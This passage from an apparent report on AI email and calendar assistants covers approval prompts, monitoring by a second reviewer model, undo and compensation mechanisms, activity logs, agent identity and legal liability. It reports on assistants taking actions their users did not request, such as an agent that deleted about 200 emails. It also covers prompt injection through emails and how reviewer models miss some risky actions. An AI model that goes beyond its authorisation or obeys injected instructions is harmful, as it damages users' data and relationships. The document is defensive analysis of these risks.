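In Yan's study, which simulated a day of email, calendar and travel tasks, seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions.

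The decisions of these 34 people varied with the action. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may have found useful. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

Another group received fewer prompts because a model reviewed the actions first. The model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. People then approved 46.1% of those seven. People who had set their own rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that they were asked about. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

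Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that unwanted actions made up more than a third of the actions they saw, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. The studies also differed in their tasks and prompt wording. But if people are less alert when problems are rare, approval steps will become less effective as assistants improve.

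Users may review a whole plan more carefully than a series of individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The rejections suggest that people were reading the plans, although some were probably requests for a different approach. An assistant clearing out an inbox could present one list of the newsletters it proposes to archive and the messages it proposes to delete, instead of asking 50 separate questions.

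### Review by a second model

If people don't read approval requests, another model can check the assistant's actions instead. Claude Code's Auto mode uses one to block actions that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the assistant's actions. It doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, so the assistant can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. It also doesn't receive the emails, files or web pages the assistant has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and the model reasons more carefully only about the actions this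 check flags.

In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A reviewer for an email assistant could make the same mistake by treating "clean up my inbox" as permission to delete messages permanently.

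Ambiguous requests are harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the reviewing model.

In the later experiment with paid testers, Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that Auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

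These results concern code, where the danger is often visible in the command itself. But in an ordinary calendar mistake, such as choosing the budget review instead of lunch with Tim, the model's action may contain only a new time and an event ID. A reviewer that can't see the search results can't tell that the ID belongs to the wrong meeting. The user would notice at once, provided the approval request named the event. Showing the reviewer the search results would help it find such mistakes, but would also expose it to any instructions hidden in those results.

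Automatic review is better suited to catching dangerous actions than to catching wrong choices among ordinary ones. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether to ask depends on how likely the assistant is to make a mistake, how likely the user is to notice it, and how much it would cost. Let p be the probability of an error, d the chance that the user catches it, L the cost of the error and c the cost of the interruption. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because the user still misses some errors. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

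p × d × L > c

Suppose the assistant makes a mistake in 2% of its calendar changes, and the user loses 30 minutes to each mistake. If the user catches every mistake when asked, asking saves an average of 36 seconds per change. If the user catches only one mistake in ten, asking saves 3.6 seconds, so a five-second interruption takes more time than it saves. The table uses the same invented 2% error rate.

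| Cost of a mistake | Saved per question if the user catches every mistake | Saved if the user catches one in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 5 hours | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

Each unnecessary question wastes a few seconds and may also make the next important one less useful. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of people who caught the dangerous command fell from about 17% to about 5% as the prompts accumulated. By the formula, with a 2% error rate and a 30-minute loss, a question would save 6.1 seconds on average at the higher catch rate, barely enough to justify a five-second interruption, and only 1.8 seconds at the lower one.

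A more detailed request takes longer to read, so it makes sense only for more serious actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the best version took about 17 seconds longer than those who saw the short description and caught another 31 of every 100 unsafe requests. If those figures held at an error rate of 2%, the extra detail would be worthwhile when a mistake wastes more than about 46 minutes of the user's time. The true threshold is probably higher, because people may catch fewer mistakes when mistakes are rare, and those who saw the detailed version also refused more legitimate requests (14.2% compared with 8.3%).

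The formula treats each action separately, but an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for longer tasks that compares the time spent on checks with the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, checking during the task instead of only at the end reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. For an assistant arranging a trip, a good time to check is after it has chosen the dates and before it has invited anyone.

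Some harm from mistakes is hard to measure in minutes, such as the embarrassment of sending a private message to a client. Mistakes can also affect people other than the user whom the assistant asks. If the assistant moves a six-person meeting by mistake and each person loses 30 minutes, the group loses three hours. Even if the user catches only one mistake in ten, asking saves the group an average of 21.6 seconds per change, which is more than the five seconds the interruption takes. For a reminder that only the user sees, asking would save an average of only 3.6 seconds, so the assistant would do better to make the change and report it.

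## Which actions can be undone

An assistant that acts first and reports afterwards leaves the user to put its mistakes right, which isn't always possible.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the former state, repairable if nobody can but a further action can make up for the effects, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true restoration: the assistant must have a full record of the former state, it must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen the change or acted on it. Moving a reminder usually meets all three conditions, but moving a meeting fails the third as soon as a guest reads the notice.

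Sent email is harder to classify. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats it as irreversible because the software can't restore the former state by itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible only if nothing can compensate for it or compensating would be too burdensome. An email with the wrong meeting time is then repairable, since a short correction usually fixes the mistake, but an email that sends a client someone else's test results is not. This definition is closer to what users care about, though software would have to evaluate the content of each email to apply it.

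| Action | Class | How to undo or repair it | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label a message | Reversible | Remove the label | Nothing, if the assistant recorded which messages it labelled |
| Archive a message | Reversible | Move it back to the inbox | A deadline the user missed meanwhile |
| Move a message to the trash | Reversible for a limited time | Move it out again | Nothing, until the provider empties the trash |
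| Delete a message permanently | Usually irreversible on a personal account | Ask an administrator, on a work account | The loss of the only copy |
| Send an email | Reversible for seconds, then repairable or irreversible | Cancel it before it leaves, or send a correction | The recipient's copy, and anything they did because of it |
| Forward an email | As for sending, but more often irreversible | Cancel it before it leaves, or ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of what other people wrote |
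| Create an event | Reversible without guests, repairable with them | Delete it | Invitations that guests have already read |
| Move an event with guests | Repairable | Restore the old time and tell the guests | Changed plans or a lost room |
| Cancel an event with guests | Repairable | Restore it or create it again | Missing replies, and perhaps a lost room |
| Decline an invitation | Repairable | Accept it and write to the organiser | A place the organiser has given to someone else |
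| Change a forwarding rule | Reversible until a message matches the rule, then irreversible for that message | Restore the old rule | Every message already forwarded |

According to Google's *Delete an event*, when a user removes an event they were invited to, Google Calendar notifies the organiser that the user has declined. An assistant told to tidy up the calendar could therefore unintentionally decline several meetings.

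### Time limits at Google and Microsoft

Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, *Delete or recover Gmail messages* and, for workplaces, *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* give the limits for Gmail. Microsoft's support site explains when Outlook users can cancel or recall a message, and its *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* gives a longer limit for that program. Microsoft's *Change how long permanently deleted items are kept* gives the periods for deleted Outlook items.

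| What the user wants back | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message just sent | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds in Outlook.com, up to 120 in Outlook for Mac |
| A message already delivered | No recall | Recall only within one organisation, and only if the recipient hasn't opened it |
| A message in the trash | 30 days | Depends on the account's settings |
| A permanently deleted message | Nothing for the user. Workplace administrators have 25 days | 14 days by default on work accounts, 30 at most |
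| A deleted event | 30 days | On work accounts, the same 14 to 30 days after permanent deletion |

Work accounts can give users more time to recover deleted items than the table suggests, because the periods can run one after another. The University of Delaware's *Exchange Online* describes a mailbox that keeps deleted items for 30 days and then lets the user recover them for another 14.

The "undo" button for a sent message works only while the provider briefly holds the message before sending it. Google describes this as a button in Gmail's own window, so it may not cover messages an assistant sends through the programming interface. Even if it did, a 30-second delay wouldn't help someone whose assistant sends email overnight.

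Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on which command the assistant uses. According to *Method*, Google's developer page on Gmail's delete command, the command erases a message immediately, and developers should prefer the one that moves it to the trash. Similarly, if someone deletes a repeating event in Google Calendar with the option "This and following events", those events skip the trash and nobody can restore them.

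### Why disclosure has no undo

Reading an email doesn't change the mailbox, so there is nothing to undo. The harm comes if the assistant passes on what it read. The user can ask the recipient to delete the message, but can't check for other copies or make the recipient forget it. The user can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

Waghmare and Sufi treat reading as harmless in itself, but once an agent has read data, their software classes any action that could send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have paused all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that required approval before changes. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have prompted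 the user 1,904 times, nine more than under the simpler rule. All 11 extra harmful actions were caught because the rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

### Moving the wrong six-person meeting

Suppose the assistant makes the mistake from the earlier example and moves Thursday's six-person budget review, instead of lunch with Tim, from 2pm to 7pm. The user notices an hour later. One update puts the review back at 2pm, and the calendar looks as it did before.

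An assistant can move a calendar event back to its original time, but by then the guests may have read the notice of the change and acted on it. One may have agreed to see a client at 2pm, another may have arranged childcare for the evening, and a different team may have booked the room. The restored event doesn't show these commitments, so an assistant that reports only "I've moved it back" leaves out the harder part of the repair, which is resolving the conflicts.

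The assistant also has to decide whom to notify about the correction. According to Google's developer page on changing events, *Events*, a program can notify all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. Restoring the time silently would spare everyone another email, but some guests might still turn up at 7pm. The assistant should send the correction to everyone who received the first notice, and ask the user before promising that the 2pm meeting will go ahead.

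To move a meeting back to its original time, the assistant must have saved the old start and end times with their time zone, the room, the guest list and each guest's reply before moving it. It also needs the event's identifier and a note of whether it moved one meeting or a whole series. After the move, it should record who received a notice and the version number the calendar gave the changed event.

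The version number matters because somebody else may already have fixed the mistake. Suppose Anna, one of the guests, sees that 7pm is wrong and moves the review to Friday morning, when all six people are free. If the assistant then restores the saved copy, it undoes Anna's change and sends out a third notice. Google's *Get specific versions of resources* describes a way to prevent this, using an "etag", a value attached to every event that changes whenever the event does. The assistant sends the etag from its own change with the request to restore the old time, and Google refuses the request with error 412 if the event has changed since.

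The assistant can sometimes still undo a change after a refusal. If Anna only added a line to the description, the assistant can fetch the latest version of the event, restore the time and keep her line. If she changed the time, it should leave the event alone and ask the user.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem on text files. After an agent edited a file, another writer changed a separate paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file undid that edit but also erased the later work in all four tests. A version check left the file unchanged in all four, and a merge removed the agent's edit while keeping the later work. When both edits were to the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. The tests were small and didn't cover two people writing at the same moment.

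### How engineers build an undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people check an agent's results after it acts instead of approving each action beforehand. The design relies on undoing actions where possible and otherwise on "damage confinement". For example, the software can copy an email before deleting it, and a user who fears a misdirected message can let the agent read email but not send it. But the saved copies are another store of private mail that somebody has to protect and eventually delete.

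A delay before sending works better for messages that can wait, such as a reply to a newsletter editor, than for urgent ones, such as a reply to someone waiting outside the door. An assistant could hold its outgoing mail for ten minutes, much longer than Gmail does, and show the user what it is about to send.

A draft area extends the idea to a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change a trial copy of the user's files while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Software then checks the changes and messages together, and either applies or discards them. An assistant could reorganise a week of meetings the same way, showing the user the finished week before any guest received a notice. Before applying the changes, the software would have to check the real calendar again, because other people may have edited it.

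Engineers handle actions that have already taken effect with compensating actions, such as cancelling an unwanted invitation. Database researchers described this method in 1987 and called it "sagas". According to *POLAR* (2026), a 2025 system called SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it plans the task, then runs them in reverse order if a step fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs completed actions. When something fails, the system first retries, then looks for an alternative, and only then compensates, starting with the actions that depend on others. For example, if an assistant has booked a room, created an event there and invited guests, it should withdraw the invitations before it gives up the room.

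Compensating for an earlier action can also fail. In a comparison of recovery systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one of them, Planarian, works only if compensating actions exist and succeed. For example, an assistant can't restore a room booking if another team has taken the room and refuses to leave.

Caps on how many messages an assistant can delete without approval limit the damage when the other methods fail. A single request can permanently delete 1,000 Gmail messages, according to Muhammad's *Gmail API batchDelete*. A cap of 20 would have saved most of the 200-odd emails that OpenClaw deleted from Summer Yue's inbox. The cap has to apply to the whole task, because otherwise an assistant could delete 1,000 messages in 50 batches of 20.

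### How well recovery works in tests

Few systems offer a way to undo actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state. Only 27 included a way to roll back changes, and even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world.

Cordon has some of the best results. In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection caused the harmful effect every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these effects beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, Cordon blocked a clean-up command because the command would have deleted too many files. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so it may do less well on others. It also can't retract a message after releasing it from the outbox.

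*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which the server carries out a request but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. If the agent assumes the request failed and tries again, the recipient gets two emails or the customer pays twice.

In simulated business software, two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation of an action was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases where they could otherwise do the task. The stronger models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of tasks normally, but recovered in only about 21% of such cases when they just repeated failed requests.

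Recovery rose to 97% when the servers could recognise a repeated request by a label attached to it and ignore the duplicate. An assistant's maker can't arrange this alone, because the account provider's server has to support the labels. Checking before retrying, such as looking in the sent folder before resending an email, is more widely available. In a separate test with four workflows, it raised recovery from 43% to 75%. Both methods did worse when the failure happened halfway through a change. Recovery was then 0% with labels on individual requests and 26% with checking first.

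*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined another weakness of agents that work through the screen by putting them into a wrong state partway through a task. Left to continue by themselves, the agents rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly telling the agents to restore the earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, which suggests that they had some ability they weren't using.

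Attempts at recovery didn't always help agents complete their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each model was run only twice, so these differences could be chance, and newer models may recover better. Still, an agent that tries to undo its actions by clicking through the interface can make things worse, so an email assistant should use ordinary software to restore saved values wherever it can.

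### Can undo replace asking first?

Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. This is plausible for a tidied inbox, where the user can quickly see that a bill has ended up among the newsletters. Undo also doesn't depend on people reading every approval request carefully, and many don't.

It does require them to notice the mistake later. To cover this, the earlier formula for when to ask, with its p, d, L and c, needs two more quantities. Let f be the chance that the user finds the error in time to undo it, and r what the error still costs them then, including the repair. Acting first is better when:

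p × (f × r + (d − f) × L) < c

Suppose the error rate is again 2% and a question takes five seconds. If the user catches 90% of wrongly archived messages whether the assistant asks first or archives first, and restoring each one takes ten seconds, the left side is about 0.2 seconds, so the assistant should archive first. If the user would still catch 90% when asked but finds only half afterwards, and each missed message wastes 30 minutes, the left side rises to 14.5 seconds, and asking is better. The numbers are invented, but they show that an easy undo is of little use if people don't find the mistakes.

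The six-person meeting fails the test for a different reason. Even if the user is as likely to catch the error afterwards as beforehand, fixing it might take each person ten minutes, or an hour in total. With a 90% chance of catching the error, the left side is about 65 seconds, far more than the time a question takes.

Some mistakes do harm immediately. If the assistant forwards a password-reset link to a criminal, the criminal may use it within a minute. Other mistakes go unnoticed until they can no longer be undone, as when someone looks in March for a contract that the assistant moved to the trash in January. A forwarding rule can do harm immediately and also go unnoticed. Finding such errors depends on the assistant's activity record.

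Waghmare and Sufi suggest that when an agent can fully restore the former state, it should act and then report. For repairable actions, it should ask first or stay within a budget the user has approved, and it should never take irreversible actions on its own. Deciding which class an action belongs to is difficult. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI help, only 75 matched the review's ratings, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a more serious class.

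One cause of disagreement was whether to count notifications sent as a side effect. The pair's current rules exclude them and depend only on whether the agent can restore the changed data. Calendar notifications should count, because people change their plans when they receive them. An assistant could then label, archive and trash a limited number of messages without asking, but it would ask before moving the budget review, even if it could easily restore the old time.

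## Records of what the assistant did, and who answers for it

A user who finds a budget review moved from 2pm to 7pm needs to know how that happened before moving it back. The calendar looks the same whether the assistant picked the wrong meeting, a colleague moved the review on purpose, or a stranger's email tricked the assistant into moving it.

### What a useful record contains

An activity record lists what the assistant read and changed, when, and on whose request. This invented entry covers the budget review.

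| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Monday 30 November 2026, 10:42 |
| Request | "Move lunch with Tim to 7pm", typed by the account holder |
| Material read | Calendar search for "Tim", this week. Two results: "Lunch with Tim" (Tuesday) and "Budget review" (Thursday) |
| Tool called | update_event, on "Budget review" |
| Before | Thursday, 2pm to 3pm |
| After | Thursday, 7pm to 8pm |
| Approval | None. The user's settings allow calendar changes without asking |
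| Notices sent | To all guests |
| Assistant and grant | The assistant's name and model version, using the calendar grant of 12 September |

From this entry, the user can tell who moved the meeting and why. The user asked the assistant to move lunch with Tim, its search returned two events, and it moved the wrong one. If the user had only asked "What's on this week?" and the assistant had read a stranger's invitation, the user would have good reason to suspect prompt injection. A log that lists only changes wouldn't show the request or what the assistant had read.

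As with approval requests, ordinary software should write the entry from the calls it runs. If the user later asks the model why it moved the meeting, it will generate a plausible answer from what remains of the conversation, and that answer may be wrong. Even a good record can show only what text the model received, not why it chose one search result over the other.

### Who can see which log

Several parties keep records of the same action, and each record leaves something out.

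| Record | What it can show | Who can usually read it | What it tends to lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's history | The request and the assistant's replies | The user | Old values, and much of what the assistant read |
| Assistant maker's log | The request, the model version and the tool calls | The maker's staff | Changes that other people made later |
| Account provider's log | Which program's token made the change | The provider | The request behind the change |
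| Employer's audit log | Events across the company's accounts | Administrators | The request, unless the assistant passes it on |

Administrators have the best tools for checking what an assistant did. Google's *Calendar log events* describes a log they can consult when users notice unexpected changes to their events. The log also tracks the email notifications those changes caused, and entries usually appear within half an hour. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) reports that the Gmail log is now open to more administrators and to their own software. It also reports a new "message content accessed" event for Gemini, so the log can show what Google's assistant read as well as what it sent.

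Logs of what an agent reads are less common than logs of what it changes. Google Cloud turns off data-access logs for its own MCP servers by default because the logs can be very large. A company that keeps this default may be able to tell that an agent changed a record but not which records it read beforehand.

People with private accounts have much less of a record. They mainly have the sent folder, the calendar itself and the conversation with the assistant, which they may have deleted. The event data that Google gives to developers has fields for an event's creator and the time of its last change, but none for who or what made that change. European users can ask the assistant's maker for a copy of their personal data, but the maker normally has a month to reply. A label on the calendar event, such as "Moved by ChatGPT, Monday 10:42", would be more useful.

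The assistant's maker and the account provider would have to cooperate to connect the request with the change. For example, the assistant could attach a reference number to each call, and the provider could store it. Google already does something similar within its own products. When a Workspace Studio automation sends an email or edits a file, the audit event now includes the automation's identifier and owner, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). An administrator can go directly from that event to a page for suspending the automation's access. When Google announced this in August, it applied only to newly created automations.

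### When the assistant looks like the user

The guests at the budget review received a notice in the user's name, with no indication that software had moved the meeting. Engineers call this impersonation. It leads people to blame the user for the assistant's mistakes, and it can also let a user falsely blame the assistant for their own.

The provider may know more than the guests about who made a change. It issued the token to a particular program, so it can distinguish a change made through ChatGPT's connection from one made in the user's own calendar app. But if an agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, the provider may see only the user's browser. Many companies make attribution harder by sharing credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

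A token can instead name both parties. Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth published in 2020, has a "sub" field for the person whose authority the program is using and an "act" field for the program that is acting. A provider that copies both into its log can record "changed by the assistant, for Maria". A procedure called "on-behalf-of" doesn't necessarily identify both parties, though. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* says the company's flow of that name requires the user's consent, and its *Agent 365 Identity* says the agent acts "as if the user is performing" the actions. Microsoft promises strong auditing on the latter page, but meeting guests would still see only the user's name unless the calendar also displayed the agent's.

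An automation in Workspace Studio runs under its owner's identity, but for new automations, other people can by default see both the automation's name and its owner's. Administrators can choose to show only the owner. Showing both names seems the better default for email assistants too, because a recipient then knows whom to ask about a strange message.

### Assistants with their own accounts

An assistant can also have its own account. Google announced its Gemini agent for workplaces on 8 October 2026. According to *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (Dotson, 2026), the agent can create smaller "coworker" agents with their own identities, storage and email addresses ending in @agents.company.com. These agents can use only the context that the user or team members give them. The main agent also works inside each employee's Gmail and Calendar (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini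 at Work 2026*), so a company may have both arrangements at once.

*Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that the Gemini agent began as a private preview for enterprise customers. On 9 December, *Bringing the Gemini agent to businesses everywhere* (Pichai, 2026) announced its expansion to businesses worldwide.

Microsoft has a similar design. Its agents can have a mailbox and a place in the company's organisation chart, and the directory marks them as agents. They have no passwords, and each is permanently tied to the software instance that created it.

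A separate account for a coworker agent makes it obvious who sent an email, and the company can close it without disturbing anyone else's. The account also starts out empty, so the agent can't read an employee's old mail unless somebody shares it, whereas an assistant with access to the employee's Gmail can usually search the whole mailbox. But if three managers use the same agent, its address doesn't show which of them asked it to cancel a meeting, so the log still has to record who made each request.

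Logs still have gaps when agents have their own user accounts. An earlier Microsoft help page says that audit logs didn't distinguish agents by default, and that operations started from an agent's own account appeared as a user's. Microsoft has since added an "agentType" field that identifies agents. These logs cover sign-ins and changes to an organization's directory, so they don't show which email an agent read. Microsoft's pages also conflict on what happens when somebody deletes an agent. One says its user account is deleted too, while the other says the account stays, unable to sign in, until an administrator removes it.

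Private users mostly can't use this arrangement yet. They could open a second email account for an assistant and share a calendar with it, but friends might not recognise the address.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to arrange a trip, and it hands the hotel booking to a travel agent run by another company. The travel agent needs the dates and perhaps permission to add one event. It doesn't need the user's inbox. Each agent in such a chain should therefore receive no more authority than the one before it had:

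user's authority ⊇ scheduling assistant's ⊇ travel agent's

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that ordinary OAuth tokens are a poor way to control delegated authority. Each handover would need another token nested inside the last, and a token's contents can't be changed after the provider issues it. They propose a central graph of who has delegated what to whom. Before each action, software checks the agent's identity and the authority it holds at that moment. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiring after 10 seconds or allowing the agent to read a mailbox only from within the company network.

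They prove that adding these rules preserves a company's existing permissions, and they measure the extra processing time on large artificial examples. This is useful evidence that the checks could work inside one company. But the trip requires two competing companies to share such a graph, and the results don't show that they would.

A token can at least record who acted earlier in the chain. In Token Exchange, the travel agent's token would name the user in "sub" and the travel agent in "act", with the scheduling assistant nested inside "act" as the previous actor. However, the standard includes earlier actors only for information, and servers must not base access decisions on them.

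Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can prove which agent is acting but can't guarantee what it will do. If the scheduling assistant requests the wrong week, every later agent may have valid authority to book it. Investigators can find such a mistake afterwards only if each agent logs the instruction it received and who sent it.

### The privacy cost of a detailed log

The sample entry is useful because it contains the user's request and the events the assistant read. If the search had also returned "Mum's scan", the log would contain a relative's medical appointment. A year of such entries would be a second copy of the most sensitive parts of the user's email and calendar, and in a workplace the employer might be able to read it.

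Redaction can remove much of this. The log can store each email's identifier instead of its text, so anyone investigating needs permission to open the original. If somebody later deletes the email, though, the entry no longer shows what the assistant read. The log could also store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, to check whether a surviving copy matches. A hash does little to hide a short field such as a date, because anyone can calculate the code for every day of the year and look for a match.

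An assistant could also keep different parts of the entry for different periods. It might keep old values and search results for 30 days, the same period Gmail keeps messages in the trash, and keep the time, tool and approval for a year. A user who discovers a mistake in March could still see that the assistant made it in January, though not the details. Turning off a log doesn't necessarily delete its existing entries. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* explains that when a company stops sharing Workspace data with Google Cloud, existing entries remain until their retention period ends.

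Access controls matter most for users' recorded requests, since people may tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell their manager. An administrator investigating a moved meeting needs to know when it was moved and which program moved it, and could ask separately to see the request if that isn't enough. The system should also log who opened the record.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose cryptographic proofs instead of disclosure. Their system checks the owner's biometrics and then proves to an outsider that an approved program ran for that owner, without revealing the private data it used. The prototype verified proofs within milliseconds. Such a proof could show that nobody had swapped the assistant for a malicious program. But the genuine program can also move the wrong meeting, and the user couldn't learn why from an encrypted proof.

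### When an assistant's message binds the user

A record may show that the assistant caused a problem, but the user may still face the consequences. Suppose the user wants only a quote for 40 lunches, but the assistant emails the caterer, "Yes, please go ahead."

The caterer can't hold the assistant to the order, because software has no legal standing of its own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as its user's tool, not an agent in the legal sense. Lin and colleagues also see AI agents as tools bound to a person or organisation, partly because agency law attributes an agent's actions to whoever it acts for.

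American statutes allow contracts to be made this way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. It doesn't cover accepting a friend's lunch invitation, which would rarely be a contract anyway.

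A very short reply can be enough to accept an offer. In 2023 a court in Saskatchewan held that a farmer had accepted a contract to sell flax by replying to a photo of the contract with a thumbs-up emoji, and ordered him to pay about C$82,000. The province's appeal court upheld the decision the next year. The farmer sent the emoji himself, but a "Sounds good" sent by an assistant would look much the same to a buyer.

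In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. California went further with a law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences.

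None of these settles the caterer's case. If a human assistant had placed the order, the caterer could rely on apparent authority, which binds an employer whose own conduct gave outsiders good reason to think the employee could act for the employer. Courts may reason similarly about software, even though it isn't legally an agent. A company that gives an AI assistant an email address at its own domain would then find it hard to deny that the assistant was acting on its behalf.

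Responsibility is even harder to settle in cases of prompt injection, where an assistant sends an email because of instructions hidden in someone else's message. It appears that no court has decided whether the user is bound by such an email. The user could compare it to a forged signature, since a stranger chose the words. The caterer could answer that it came from the user's real account, through a tool the user chose and could have set to ask before sending. The caterer's argument seems stronger if they have already bought the food, and weaker if the order was obviously strange. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents.

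### Correcting a mistaken order

UETA lets people escape the effects of some errors, but mostly errors they make when dealing with someone else's software. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop that offers no chance to correct it, they can cancel the mistaken order. They must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions about anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received. The rule refers to an error "made by the individual", so it may not help someone whose own assistant typed 100. An approval step could also count against the user, because it gave them a chance to catch the error.

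The general law of mistake may help if the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A caterer, for example, should probably question an order for 4,000 lunches from a six-person office. But this argument failed in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a platform had reversed cryptocurrency trades that programs made at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal held that the platform had no right to reverse them. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what their programmer had known and intended. A language model's developers don't write a rule for each reply, so it isn't clear whose knowledge a court would examine.

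Under the 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the UN's trade-law commission, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if that party knew or should have known that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. EU consumers already have a simpler remedy for many online purchases, which they can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. This right covers shoes in the wrong size but not a hotel room for a fixed date.

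The best step is usually to tell the other party at once. A caterer who hears within ten minutes has probably bought nothing and may agree to cancel the order. The activity record helps show that the user asked only for a quote.

### What the maker's terms leave to the user

If the caterer insists on payment, the user may want the assistant's maker to cover it, but consumer terms make this difficult. Anthropic's terms of October 2025 make users responsible for the actions Claude takes from their requests. OpenAI's terms of January 2026 offer the service "as is" and, where the law allows, limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe.

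These terms are a contract between the user and the maker, so they don't take away the caterer's rights. They also can't override mandatory consumer protections. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't let makers exclude their liability by contract. It covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for work, so it might help someone whose assistant permanently deletes years of family email. It wouldn't cover the caterer's bill, because it doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

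The user would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. No court has yet decided whether an assistant that misreads one request in fifty is defective. But the directive makes the maker's log more useful to the user, because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

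## Limits set by account providers and employers

An assistant needs the account provider's permission as well as the user's. A provider such as Google or Microsoft issues the access token, runs the server that answers each request and writes the terms of use, so it can block an assistant that the user has approved. If the account belongs to a workplace, the employer can block the assistant too.

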